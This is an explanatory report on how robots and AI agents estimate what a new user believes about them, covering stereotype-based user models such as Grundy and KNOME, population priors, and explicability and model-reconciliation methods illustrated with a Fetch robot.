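# What an agent assumes about a new user's view of it, and how it corrects the assumption

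## What an agent assumes about a person it has never met

People who meet a robot, chatbot or other artificial agent for the first time already have a view of what it is, what it can do and how it will behave. The agent needs to estimate that view to choose its first actions well, but it has no evidence yet about this particular person, so it has to start from an assumption. Designers have supplied that assumption in several ways since the late 1970s, and their choice affects which mistakes the agent makes.

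Two hypothetical new users, Dana and Owen, each have a household robot at home for its first morning. The robots are as strong as NEO, a humanoid for domestic chores whose maker, 1X, lists separate limits of 154 pounds for lifting, 55 pounds for carrying and 18 pounds for each arm. In each home, a 30-pound box of books is in the hall, and the robot goes to pick it up with both arms without saying anything.

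Dana thinks the robot can lift anything. Watching it carry the box to the study confirms this for her, so she asks it to bring a 90-pound chest upstairs and goes out to the car. The chest is within the robot's lifting limit but far over its carrying limit, so the robot can only lift it off the floor. Owen thinks the robot can do nothing. When it reaches for his box of books, he expects a crash, so he grabs the box first and carries it himself. As a result, he sees nothing that could change his mind.

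Dana and Owen are both plausible. According to *Warning*, a study of the expectations that robot design creates, people with little or no experience of robots judge a new one by its surface appearance and actions, and draw on loosely related experience such as media depictions. A human shape, for example, may lead them to expect conversation. Opinions also differ. In a poll on humanoid robots and housework for Live Science's *'Maybe robots can maintain houseplants'* (September 2026), which more than 600 readers answered, 42% would hand over their chores and 36% would not trust the robot with their dishes or their data. The poll can't establish the proportion of Danas to Owens, because the respondents selected themselves and the question was about willingness. Someone can believe that a robot washes dishes well and still not want it in the kitchen.

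Newcomers also run their own tests. For The Straits Times' *I hired a humanoid robot to help clean my home* (June 2026), a reporter in Shenzhen booked a cleaning visit from Quanta X1 Pro, a wheeled robot with two arms. It began by scanning the living room to work out what it could do there. The reporter put out a damp cloth and a bottle of detergent to see whether it could wipe a table, a task it didn't usually do. It made wiping motions, moved the bottle out of the way and left the breadcrumbs. The reporter learned more about what the robot could do, but the robot could not have learned what the reporter expected by scanning the furniture.

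### Three models of a user

An agent can model what a person wants, what the person knows about the world, and what the person believes about the agent. Dana wants the chest upstairs, may not know that the stair carpet is loose, and believes that the robot can carry 90 pounds. A robot could model her wishes correctly and still be unable to explain why she asked it to move the chest and then walked away. From here on, the problem of the unmet user concerns what she believes about the robot. This is her *view of the agent*, which many researchers call her mental model of it.

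Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, call a robot's estimate of how a person views it a second-order model, because it is a model of somebody else's model. An estimate of a person's goals or factual knowledge is first-order. In *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), a robot with a first-order model assumes the person acts without considering what the robot might do, while a robot with a second-order model assumes the person takes it into account. The same paper describes a shared mental model, in which everyone on the team has the same expectations and reasons in the same way.

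The most developed notation comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe a planning model by five components: the facts that can be true or false, the available actions with their preconditions and effects, the starting state, the goal, and the cost of each action. They then distinguish three such models:

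- M^R is the robot's own model, the one it plans with. For the robot in the hall, it includes the precondition that a load to be carried weigh no more than 55 pounds.
- M^H is the person's model of their own task and abilities. Owen's might contain a bad back and a preference for two light trips over one heavy one.
- M_h^R is the person's model of the robot. It has the same five components, filled with what the person believes. Dana's version lacks the weight limit. Owen's has preconditions that do not exist, or no carrying action at all.

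M^R and M^H are meant to be executable, so the robot can carry out a plan that works in M^R, and the person can carry out one that works in M^H. M_h^R contains expectations, so a plan that works in it may be impossible in practice, as Dana's plan for the chest is. The robot never has M_h^R itself, only an estimate of it, which Sreedharan and colleagues mark with a tilde.

Recordings of people doing the task generally can't provide that estimate. Sreedharan and colleagues explain in a footnote that traces of people's own behaviour carry information about M^H, not M_h^R. A film of Owen moving house would show that he makes many trips and avoids the heavy boxes, but a neighbour with the same bad back and complete faith in robots would behave the same way. The exception is a person who assumes that the robot is just like them, because the two models are then the same.

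Useful evidence has to come from what people do towards the robot, or near it. Brooks and Szafir tested how well such behaviour reveals a person's view of a robot. They had 102 people online steer a character across a grid, past a virtual robot that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed goal or chased them. Participants learned beforehand which of the four they faced, practised once and had to pass a check question, so the experimenters knew each person's true view. The researchers used ten people's data to tune their program and tested it on the other 92. From the moves alone, it picked the correct view 45.2% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and the correct view was among its top two 78.5% of the time, against 50%. Most errors were confusions between the stationary robot and the fixed-goal one, both safe to pass closely, or between the random robot and the chaser, both best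 avoided. We can therefore learn more from a person's path about whether they think a robot is safe than about why. The program also had advantages that a household robot would lack, since it had access to each person's destination, had only four views to choose from and could treat those views as fixed.

### Six possible defaults

Until the agent has such evidence about a person, the designer has to use a *default* in place of M_h^R. The default is the view of the agent that the agent attributes to that person.

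One default is to assume that the person knows nothing about the robot. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that, in a planning model, such a person thinks every plan is feasible, because an empty model contains no preconditions for a plan to violate. Ignorance in this sense describes Dana, but it fits Owen badly because he has false beliefs about the robot.

A milder default is to assume that the person has a simplified version of the robot's model, with some of the facts deleted. The deletions can only remove obstacles, so every plan that works in the full model also works in the simplified one. The robot therefore never has to defend its own plan and only has to show why the alternative the person had in mind would fail. This assumption is wrong for someone like Owen, so Sreedharan and colleagues also let the person ask about particular steps that look impossible, and the robot answers.

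At the other extreme, the agent assumes that the person knows everything it knows. M_h^R then equals M^R, and the robot has nothing to explain. Designers sometimes make this assumption for only one part of the model. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) describes a planner that allows for people's false beliefs about the state of the world but assumes they correctly understand the robot's actions. The paper presents this as a simplification to keep the focus on beliefs about the world. The planner therefore doesn't cover Dana's case, because her error is about the robot's actions. In a technique called model reconciliation, the robot tells the person the facts about M^R that make its plan look right. This technique doesn't assume that the two models match, but it still requires some idea of where they differ.

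The designer can instead assign the person to a class. If someone mentions a job in engineering, the agent assumes that they know what a payload is, expect prototypes to fail, and will read the manual. This set of assumptions is a *stereotype*, and it saves many questions as long as the traits in it occur together.

An agent may also assume that a new person resembles earlier users. If fifty households have shown what they expect of a robot, their expectations form a distribution, called a *population prior*, and the robot starts from it with household fifty-one. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) gives two conditions under which this works for people's preferences. The new user must come from the same population as the earlier ones, and the earlier users must have done a comparable task. Both conditions also apply to people's views of an agent. A new product has no earlier users,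 so its agent can't start from a population prior.

The remaining default is to assume that the person could be any of several types. The robot keeps a list of candidate views, with a probability for each. The list doubles with each yes-or-no question the robot is unsure about, so k open questions give 2^k candidates. If the robot is unsure whether Dana thinks it can climb stairs, carry 90 pounds, get wet or see in the dark, it has sixteen candidates. This default assumes the least about the person, but the robot must either find a first action that suits all the candidates or begin with a *probe*, a question or action chosen because the response will show which candidate is right.

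### Prior, evidence and posterior

In probability terms, a default is a *prior*, a belief held before any observations. The belief after observations is the *posterior*. Arcanjo and colleagues define a *cold start* as the point at which the agent has observed no choices. The posterior then equals the prior, so everything the agent does for this user depends on the prior alone. More loosely, the term covers the whole early stage, when evidence about the person is scarce.

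We can describe a person's expectation that a robot will succeed as a count of imagined past successes and failures. A confident newcomer behaves as if she had already seen nine successes and one failure, so she puts the chance of success at 9/10, or 0.90. A second newcomer, who has hardly any opinion, behaves as if he had seen one of each, so he puts it at 1/2, or 0.50. Both then watch the robot drop three boxes. Adding these three failures to the imagined ones lowers her estimate to 9/13, or about 0.69, and his to 1/5, or 0.20.

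The number of imagined attempts, ten for her and two for him, is called the *pseudo-count*. It measures how firmly someone holds a belief, not how favourable the belief is. A person with ninety imagined successes and ten imagined failures also starts at 0.90, but would only fall to 0.87 after the three dropped boxes.

A robot that assumed both newcomers started with the same belief would now be badly wrong about at least one of them, even if it had kept a perfect record of what each had seen. Brooks and Szafir make this criticism of what they call open-loop modelling, which needs to know the person's initial belief but only assumes one, then updates it from what the person has presumably seen.

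The person's behaviour can help fill that gap, because the robot's belief about the person follows the same rule as the person's belief about the robot. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all newcomers are like Dana and half are like Owen, and that 60% of the Danas but only 5% of the Owens ask for help with heavy furniture in the first hour. Danas who ask then make up 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 of all newcomers, and Owens who ask make up 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. If a newcomer asks, the probability that this person is a Dana rises from 0.50 to 0.30/0.325, or about 0.92. If the robot had started by believing that only one newcomer in twenty was like Dana, the same request would have raised the probability only to about 0.39.

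### Asking, stepping in and delegating

A wrong view of an agent does damage because people act on it, starting with what they ask for. In *Expectation Alignment* (2024), Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a robot that can press one of two switches and then do nothing more. One switch leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor instructs the robot through a reward function, a rule that scores its actions. She wants the safe outcome but has the switches the wrong way round, so she rewards the press that leads to the unsafe one. More careful scoring would not help, because she would believe that any reward function that sent the robot to the safe state led to the unsafe one. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the robot should work out what outcome she expected rather than look for her one true reward function, because no single function serves in both her model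 and its own. *Goal Alignment* (2023) makes the more general point that a user's beliefs about an agent skew any information the user gives it. An agent that takes requests at face value therefore assumes by default that the person who made them understood what it would do.

People's views of an agent also affect when they step in and what they hand over. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed twelve professional designers over two days as they shared a canvas with CLEO, an agent that carries out design tasks while the user keeps working. They used 255 turns of interaction and follow-up interviews to model the designers' decisions, which depended largely on whether a designer already had an idea of what the agent could do with the task. Designers who had such an idea, and had more important work of their own, let the agent work alone. Those who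 lacked one watched the agent, sometimes until it finished, and so learned what to expect next time.

Designers watched the agent in 70.2% of turns, but for different reasons. Some wanted to learn what it could do, while others were timing their own work to fit in with its output, so an agent that read a long look as doubt would often be mistaken. Staying out of the way is just as hard to interpret, since some designers left errors alone because correcting the agent was too much trouble. The study had twelve participants and did not vary the agent's abilities, so it describes how designers make these choices but does not show how much a mistaken view of the agent would change them.

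*From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, cites earlier research in which inaccurate or incomplete mental models led to both over-reliance and unwarranted scepticism. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to express the size of such errors. In its framework, a person has several possible robots in mind, each with a probability. The person's trust rises with the average of these robots' chances of doing the job, weighted by those probabilities. The level of trust is appropriate when this average equals the real robot's chance of doing the job.

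Suppose Dana thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the robot is one that would certainly get the chest upstairs, and a 0.2 probability that it is one that certainly would not. She then puts the chance of success at 0.8, when it is really close to zero. Owen might put the chance of a safe trip with the box of books at 0.1 when it is really 0.95. Dana overestimates the robot about as much as Owen underestimates it. A standard warning about weight limits, given to every new user, would make Dana's estimate more accurate but would probably reinforce Owen's mistake.

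## Sorting users into novices and experts in Grundy and KNOME

If a warning about weight limits helps Dana but makes Owen worse, a designer could write two first messages and have the robot choose between them. The robot would then need a quick way to tell which kind of person it has met. Elaine Rich worked on a similar problem in the late 1970s with Grundy, a program that recommended novels. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) compares Grundy to a librarian who meets a stranger, guesses their age and education at a glance, asks a question or two and starts suggesting books. Grundy couldn't see its users, so it asked them for their names and a few single-word descriptions of themselves.

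### Building a reader from a few words

A stereotype in Grundy was a list of traits, each with a value and a rating. Many values ran from −5 to +5. The ratings ran from 0 to 1000 and showed how confident Grundy should be that a member of the class had the trait. The sports-person stereotype, for example, gave a reader 5 for thrills at a rating of 700, −5 for romance at 500 and −2 for education at 500. It left out many traits, such as piety, so Grundy usually needed several stereotypes to describe a reader.

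Each stereotype had triggers that activated it. The name John triggered the stereotype of a man. Saying that he didn't watch television marked a user as a "non-TV person", who was probably educated and serious, and the chance that this stereotype fitted was rated at 800. Rich acknowledges in a note on this trigger that the user might simply be unable to afford a set. Stereotypes could also trigger each other. For example, "scientist" triggered "educated person" with a rating of 900.

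Grundy assigned every user a stereotype called ANY-PERSON, whatever they typed. This stereotype supplied middling values with very low confidence ratings, so almost any specific evidence would replace them. It also kept Grundy from suggesting something offensive before there was evidence of what the user would tolerate.

When stereotypes gave different values for a numerical trait, Grundy averaged them, weighting each value by its rating. The feminist stereotype put piety at −5 with a rating of 800. If another stereotype had put it at +2 with a rating of 400, the result would have been (−5 × 800 + 2 × 400) / 1200, or about −2.7. Grundy also lowered the result's rating to reflect the conflict, and recorded which stereotypes the result came from. In one of Rich's sample models, three stereotypes with conflicting values for piety produced −3 with a rating of only 423, while two whose values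 for sexual openness agreed produced 5 with a rating of 960.

Rich prints a session with a new user, John Greene, who described himself in thirteen words, three of which Grundy didn't recognize. Grundy inferred from the word "jewish" that he was politically liberal and interested in God, and suggested *Earth Angels*, a novel about a girl who trains as a nun and backs out just before her final vows. He said it didn't appeal to him. Grundy then asked about its reasons for the choice, starting with those it was least confident in: the depth of the characters, the amount of romance and the book's politics. The mistake emerged only at the fourth question, about the relationship of man to God. Grundy corrected that one belief and stopped there to spare him more questions. It based its next two suggestions on the word "eccentric". He had already read and liked one of the books, and he thought the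 other sounded good.

### What the readers changed, and what the trial measured

Readers' answers also altered the stereotypes themselves, for the benefit of later users. For a numerical trait, the rule was

new value = (c × old value + observed value) / (c + 1),

where c is a constant. Suppose c is 9 and the stereotype of a man has a 4 for suspense. A man whose own value turns out to be −1 lowers it to (36 − 1)/10, or 3.5. The constant works like a pseudo-count that never grows, so the thousandth reader has as much influence as the first. Rich would have preferred to let early readers count for more and later ones for less, but that meant storing a measure of the evidence behind every prediction. She chose a large constant instead, because she didn't want a few atypical users to distort the system and thought the starting values were reasonable.

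When a prediction was confirmed, Grundy also raised the ratings of the stereotype and the triggers that had activated it. It lowered them all when a prediction failed, because it could not distinguish a wrong stereotype from one applied to the wrong person. Each change equaled the rating of the new information divided by the old rating, so high ratings changed very little. For example, evidence rated 900 changed a prediction's rating of 600 by only 1.5 points.

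Rich observed 23 people using Grundy. At the end of each conversation, the program also suggested some books at random, as a control. Users said that 72% of the suggestions based on the model looked good (102 of 141), compared with 47% of the random ones (54 of 114). Some of this difference may have come from better descriptions rather than from the stereotypes, because Grundy normally described the features of a book that should interest the reader, but in the random condition it picked the features at random too. Users also judged the books only from short descriptions, and nobody checked whether they enjoyed reading them.

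The stereotype of a man changed most, because Grundy used it most. Its initial values for enjoying suspense and fast plots were high, and both fell considerably during the trial. Rich (1983) explains in *Users are individuals* that the men who used Grundy were all university faculty and graduate students, who tended to prefer philosophy to plot. She had based the initial stereotypes on her own intuitions; later designers would estimate user types from data or have language models write the defaults. She was encouraged that the program could adjust its stereotypes to fit its actual users, but with so few users, most of the 90 stereotypes had little chance to adjust.

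A prediction can also be wrong when several stereotypes agree on it. Grundy predicted that ten people would be interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine were. The tenth fitted the stereotypes of a scientist, an artist and a contemplative person, all of which predicted the interest, but he said he definitely wasn't interested.

### Why not design for the typical user?

Rich's 1983 paper argues that designing one system for a typical user, the obvious alternative to sorting users, fails when users differ in ways that call for opposite designs. Research on expert users of text editors suggested minimizing keystrokes, while research on people learning an editor suggested full commands resembling English. A compromise would make experts type too much and still leave novices with commands that are hard to decode.

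According to Rich, asking people to describe their own expertise doesn't solve the problem either, because they judge themselves unreliably and don't want to answer many questions before starting work. She was building a help program for Scribe, a document formatter, that estimated a user's level from the concepts in their questions. People often mention concepts below their level but not above it, so a question about an advanced setting raised the estimate. If the program's answer mentioned a setting and the user immediately asked what it was, the estimate was too high.

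Grundy's trial doesn't directly support the argument against assuming a typical user, because the control was books chosen at random. A fairer control would have been a program that recommended the books most popular with university readers to everyone, which might have done quite well with such a uniform group.

### KNOME and the Unix novice

Grundy modelled users' tastes. It could learn that John Greene liked *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* without learning anything about what he expected from Grundy. KNOME, which David Chin developed at Berkeley in the 1980s, is closer to the subject of this report because it estimated what people knew about the system they were using. It was the user model in the Unix Consultant (UC), a program that answered questions typed in English about the Unix operating system.

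KNOME had stereotypes for users and a second set of categories for information. Users were novices, beginners, intermediates or experts, and facts about Unix were simple, mundane or complex. The command for deleting a file was simple, for instance, and the text editor vi was mundane. Crossing the two scales gave the default for any user and any fact:

| User | Simple facts | Mundane facts | Complex facts |
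|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | knows a few | knows none | knows none |
| Beginner | knows most | knows a few | knows none |
| Intermediate | knows all | knows most | knows a few |
| Expert | knows all | knows all | knows most |

A fourth category, esoteric, held facts that only people with special needs would learn, such as how to run a program for simulating circuits. An expert might or might not know them, so the system couldn't predict this from a user's level of expertise. The designer only had to label each fact once, rather than list what every type of user knew. Anything the system learned about a particular person overrode the default for that fact.

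Suppose a new user asks how to delete a file. The answer, the command rm, is a simple fact that the user evidently doesn't know. Intermediates and experts know all the simple facts, so the user must be a novice or a beginner. The consultant should then assume the user knows no complex facts and few or no mundane ones. It should give an example of the command with a file name filled in, and avoid explaining rm by comparing it with something more advanced.

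KNOME used words like "most" and "a few", but invented numbers make it easier to see how much follows from the question. If "most" means 80%, "a few" means 20%, and all four levels are equally likely at first, the question raises the probability that the user is a novice from 25% to 80% and lowers the probability that the user is a beginner from 25% to 20%. It also lowers the chance that the user knows any given mundane fact, such as how to use vi, from 50% to 4%, although the user has said nothing about editors.

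Now the same user asks what "ls -v" does. The command ls lists files, and the letter after it should select an option, but the consultant has no record of a -v option. The user may be mistaken, or the consultant's knowledge may have a gap. To distinguish these cases, KNOME also contained a description of what the consultant itself knew. If, according to this description, the consultant knows every option of ls, it can tell the user that -v doesn't exist. For a command it knows less completely, it can only say that it doesn't know.

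The user in this exchange believes Unix can do something it can't, much as Dana believes a robot can carry 90 pounds. But the user's mistake is about Unix, while the agent in the conversation is the consultant, the program that gives advice about Unix. A user could understand Unix perfectly and still expect far too much of the consultant. *Rules for the Implicit Acquisition of Knowledge About the User* (Kass and Finin, 1987) lists the user's beliefs about the system itself as something a user model might contain, separately from knowledge of the subject under discussion.

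### When the user contradicts the stereotype

Grundy dealt with contradictions gradually. Finin and Drager (1986), in *GUMS 1*, proposed a sharper rule for a general user modelling system that other programs could consult. If a new fact about the user contradicts the model, the system should check whether changing a default fact would resolve the contradiction. If so, it makes the change and keeps the stereotype; otherwise, it abandons the stereotype and looks for another.

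The rule depends on dividing each stereotype into certain facts and default facts. In Finin and Drager's example, a programmer certainly knows what a file is and by default knows what a file directory is. If a user turns out not to know about directories, the system drops that assumption but can still classify the user as a programmer. A user who doesn't know what a file is can't be a programmer, so the system must also drop every other assumption that came with the stereotype.

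The replacement came from higher up a tree of stereotypes. Finin and Drager's sample tree runs from programmers in general down to wizards on particular brands of computer. When dropping a default couldn't resolve a contradiction, the prototype moved up until it reached a stereotype consistent with all the facts it had been given. If none was consistent, it relied on those facts alone. It would use no stereotype for a supposed wizard who didn't know what a file was, because every stereotype in the tree inherits the certain facts about programmers, including that they know what a file is. Kobsa (1993) points out in *User Modeling* that the system never looked at parallel branches. It could discover that someone was not an expert on one machine, but not that they were an expert on another.

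Grundy immediately changed its assumption about John Greene's views on God but kept its assumption about his liberal politics, although it had inferred both from the same word. It changed the stereotypes behind the mistake only slightly. This is sensible if Greene belongs to the class and is an exception in one respect. If a program has put a user in the wrong class, its other assumptions about that user are suspect too, and GUMS discards such assumptions in one step.

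This speed depends on the GUMS designer knowing which facts are certain. If a programmer used to IBM mainframes, where files are called data sets, said he had never heard of a file, GUMS might drop a stereotype that was right about nearly everything else. Gradual revision would have kept the stereotype, but it would also take longer to correct a real misclassification. Kass and Finin (1989), in *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems*, add that nobody had a clear method for resolving conflicts between two defaults or two stereotypes. Grundy's weighted average worked well enough for tastes in fiction, but it could produce a reader halfway between devout and irreligious when the real person was certain to be one or the other. Some later systems described by Kobsa had separate rules for adopting and retracting a stereotype, so a designer could make a class easy to enter and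 hard to leave, or the reverse.

### One clue, many assumptions

Stereotypes are useful because they let a system infer many beliefs about a user from one observation, but the main objection to them is that most of those beliefs have no evidence of their own. Sparck Jones (1989), in *Realism about user modelling*, imagines a travel program whose client wants to go to Istanbul by train, but not on a Sunday. The program infers that the client is religious and apologises that the only train is a "so-called Fun Special" that runs on Sundays. But the client's reason may be a birthday party that day. Sparck Jones thinks the program should just say that the only available train runs on Sundays, because that answer is useful whatever the reason. Asking about the client's religion would be no better, since it would take effort to establish something the program doesn't need.

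Rich replies, in effect, that traits are correlated. Wealthy people have usually travelled more, for example, and a program that ignores such patterns discards information. The guesses carry ratings, and in her 1983 paper Rich proposes ranking direct answers above inferences from behaviour, and those inferences above stereotypes. She also argues that a system built on stereotypes will do no worse than one designed for a typical user, because the most general stereotype is the typical user.

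I find this last claim too strong on its face, since it holds only until a trigger fires wrongly.

 

A reader whom Grundy left in ANY-PERSON got cautious, middling suggestions, while John Greene got a novel about a convent. Corrections don't fully remove the problem either, because, as Rich acknowledges, early inferences have more influence than later ones. They determine which questions the program asks and therefore what it observes. A consultant that has classified someone as a novice gives novice answers, and the user may then never ask the question that would have shown they were an expert.

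Another difficulty is that users' knowledge may not be arranged in levels. Rich's Scribe helper already rated each concept on two scales, experience with Scribe and experience with computers. A programmer new to Scribe could follow an explanation that would baffle a typist who had used it for years. Kobsa doubts that a simple line from beginner to expert can be justified empirically, and cites a 1987 study by Sutcliffe and Old in which users' familiarity with operating system commands came in clusters. KNOME might classify an experienced programmer who had just moved to Unix as a novice for asking how to delete a file. Kobsa reports that hardly anyone besides Rich tested whether user models were useful during the 1980s, so there is little trial evidence of how often this happened.

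An agent can assume less by inferring from each clue only facts closely related to it. Kass and Finin studied transcripts of about 100 conversations from a radio programme on personal finance and wrote rules for what an adviser could infer from them. If a caller says she has just rolled over two certificates of deposit, the adviser can assume that she knows the steps involved and knows that such certificates have a due date. The rule doesn't let the adviser assume that she is an expert on shares. With this approach, the designer also doesn't have to write stereotypes by hand, which Kass and Finin say could take longer than building the system's knowledge of its own subject. But the user model fills up more slowly, and a person with one quick question may leave before it contains much.

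Sparck Jones's position is closer to the designers' than her travel example suggests. She argues that programs will usually know so little about their users, and have so little time to find out more, that a very limited model may be all they can manage and all they need. She thinks this justifies stereotypes, and cites Chin's work on KNOME as an example. She adds that modest modelling is unlikely to mislead people into thinking the system is smarter than it is. But a consultant that correctly guesses a user's level from one question may seem to understand far more about that user than it does, so the guess can change the user's view of the agent.

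## Assuming the person knows what the robot knows

KNOME couldn't estimate a user's level until the user had typed something. A designer can skip the estimate by having the robot use its own model, M^R, wherever it needs the person's model of it, M_h^R. The robot then treats everyone as fully informed. Often nobody chooses this default deliberately; it arises because a planner with only one model uses it for everything.

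### The Fetch robot's extra step

Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the problem with Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple. Its tuck action does both, since the torso has to come down for the arm to rest on the base. To carry a block somewhere else, the robot plans to pick up the block, tuck, move, and put down the block.

A newcomer expects three actions: pick up, move and put down. They don't know that the arm must be tucked in and the torso down before the robot moves, or that tucking affects the torso, so the tuck looks like wasted effort. The mistake is most serious when the newcomer has the controls, because they may drive off without tucking the arm. Sreedharan and colleagues include a photograph of a Fetch robot with a fractured head to show what a mistaken model can lead to.

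*Explicability* measures how close a plan comes to what the observer expects:

E(π, M_h^R) = −min D(π, π′),

where π is the robot's plan, D is a distance between two plans, and the minimum runs over every plan π′ that the person expects. The score is 0 if the robot's plan is one of the expected plans, and negative otherwise. A person may have several plans in mind, and the robot only has to match one of them. Sreedharan and colleagues let any increasing function of this quantity serve as the score, and they usually take the expected plans to be the cheapest ones in M_h^R.

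The distance can be the difference in cost between the two plans. If every action costs 1, Fetch's plan costs 4 and the newcomer's costs 3, so the score is −1. Another measure is the fraction of actions that appear in only one of the plans, out of all the actions that appear in either. The two plans share three of four actions, so the distance is 0.25 and the score is −0.25. This measure ignores order, so a robot that tucked its arm after delivering the block would get the same score.

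### How the default hides the mismatch

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes two ways a robot can respond when its best plan would surprise an observer. It can change the plan to be closer to what the observer expects, or keep the plan and explain it. The paper's method balances the two. Fetch can't adopt the newcomer's three-action plan without risking a fall, so it has to explain its own plan.

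A robot that uses M^R in place of M_h^R does neither. The expected plans become the optimal plans in M^R, which include the robot's own best plan. That plan's distance to the nearest expected plan is 0, so its score is 0, the highest possible, and the robot has no reason to change it. The robot also sees nothing to explain, because the plan is already optimal in the model it attributes to the person. The newcomer's actual score for the plan is −1, but the robot never computes it. A longer search wouldn't reveal the error, because it would use the same wrong model, so the robot needs evidence from the person.

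The newcomer may also be making an error, by assuming that Fetch's body works like theirs. People can carry a block across a room at arm's length without falling over, so someone making this error won't expect the robot to tuck its arm first. For this person, M_h^R equals M^H, while the robot has assumed that M_h^R equals M^R. If the robot found out about the person's error, it could predict their expectations from how they carry things themselves. Learning only that its own assumption was wrong would help it much less, because a person's model can differ from M^R in many ways.

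### The smallest explanation that works

Fetch can explain the tuck through model reconciliation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed this method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* as an alternative to explanations based only on the system's own model, which they call soliloquies. An explanation is a set of changes to the person's model, M_h^R, that makes the robot's best plan also a best plan in that model. The explanation is incomplete if the person can still think of a better plan.

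The smallest set of changes that passes this test is the *minimally complete explanation*. To find it, the robot starts from the person's model and tries single changes, then pairs, and so on until its plan is the best one in the changed model. For Fetch, three missing facts give eight possible sets of changes. In both models the robot can also crouch, a separate action that lowers the torso without moving the arm.

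| What the robot tells the newcomer | Cheapest plan in the newcomer's updated model | How the robot's plan looks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | pick up, move, put down | wasteful |
| The arm must be in before a move | pick up, tuck, move, put down | best |
| The torso must be down before a move | pick up, crouch, move, put down | impossible |
| Tucking lowers the torso | pick up, move, put down | wasteful |
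| The arm must be in and the torso down | pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | impossible |
| The arm must be in; tucking lowers the torso | pick up, tuck, move, put down | best |
| The torso must be down; tucking lowers it | pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | joint best |
| All three facts | pick up, tuck, move, put down | best |

The minimal explanation that Sreedharan and colleagues give is that the arm must be tucked in before a move. This one fact is enough to make sense of the plan. But if the newcomer later reads in the manual that the torso must also be down, they will think the robot forgot to crouch, and the plan will look impossible. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore also define a *monotonic* explanation, which nothing the person later learns about the robot can undo. For Fetch, it has two facts, that the torso must be down before a move and that tucking the arm lowers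 the torso. It leaves out the arm condition that made up the minimal explanation.

The robot can only work out which facts the newcomer is missing if it knows what the newcomer believes. If it uses its own model, M^R, in place of the person's model of it, M_h^R, the search for missing facts stops immediately and returns an empty explanation. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), the original method assumed that the person's model was known, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still describes it that way. Later researchers have relaxed this assumption by learning expectations from other people's judgements, or by explaining under several candidate models.

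### Do people understand these explanations?

In 2019, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on people in a second paper called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They used a mock search-and-rescue mission in which a robot works inside a damaged building and a human commander outside has an old floor plan. The damage has closed some routes and opened others. The robot's and the commander's models differ only in their maps, which people can read without training.

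In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot. For each of 12 plans, they saw the true map and the teammate's outdated map, and marked the changes that would convince the teammate that the plan was correct and the best available. Twelve participants had no other instructions, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people can produce the explanations that the theory recommends, but they don't seem to trim them unless someone asks. The researchers told everyone to annotate the map, so the experiment can't show that people would choose to explain a plan by correcting someone's model. Many participants in the group without that limit also added written comments, and that group was less confident that map changes were sufficient than that they were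 necessary.

Some participants left out facts that a teammate could pick up by watching. If the robot drives through a corridor that the old map shows as blocked, the commander can infer that the corridor is clear. Watching would also help Owen, whose model of his household robot contains obstacles that don't exist. It wouldn't reveal a condition missing from the person's model, because seeing Fetch tuck its arm and drive off safely doesn't suggest that it would otherwise have fallen.

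The second experiment put 27 people in the commander's role. They knew that their map might differ from the robot's, and for each of 12 maps they judged whether the robot's plan was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for viewing an explanation. They could also pass without losing points. To discourage guessing, the researchers warned of a 400-point penalty for accepting a plan that couldn't be carried out, though the set contained no such plans.

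Participants who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged the plan correctly afterwards, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. The theory was less accurate about when people would ask. It predicted that participants would want an explanation when the robot's plan was worse than another route on their own map, but they didn't ask for one in about 40% of those cases. When the plan was already the best on their map, they still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the missing requests mainly to the limits of people's reasoning about plans, and the extra requests to a scoring system that encouraged caution and to the effort of checking a route.

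A robot that assumes shared knowledge until someone objects would count silence as agreement, which is a problem because people with a wrong map often didn't ask for an explanation. The rate in a home could be higher or lower than 40%. These participants had a button for requesting explanations and a warning that their map might be wrong, and a newcomer watching Fetch has neither. But they also lost points for each request, while an owner can ask without a penalty.

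The experiment also gave the robot an exact M_h^R, which it would normally lack, because the researchers had drawn the participants' maps. The results support basing explanations on a correct model of the person, but they don't show how a robot would get one.

### Why designers assume shared knowledge

Designers may build in this default because they make the same assumption about other people. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson argued in 1999 that people attribute their own knowledge to others. *The Projective Way of Knowing*, a short statement of the argument, describes this as a useful way to estimate what someone knows, but one that people often use uncritically, and so credit others with knowledge they don't have. Psychologists call this error the *curse of knowledge*. An engineer who has worked with Fetch for months may find the tuck so obvious that she never thinks to explain it.

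Teachers make similar mistakes, even though estimating what others know is part of their job. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) cites research in which teachers systematically overestimated what their students knew, across a range of ages and subjects.

*Knowing Too Much* (2008) reports experiments on how people predict the way others see them, which is a closer parallel to the robot's problem. Participants should have used only what observers could see, but they also used private information, such as how they had performed in the past. For example, someone who gives the same lecture on two evenings can compare the performances, while each audience hears only one. If the second lecture seems better to the speaker, they will tend to overestimate how much the second audience liked it. Fetch makes a similar mistake if it expects an onlooker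 to judge the tuck by a safety condition that only the robot knows about.

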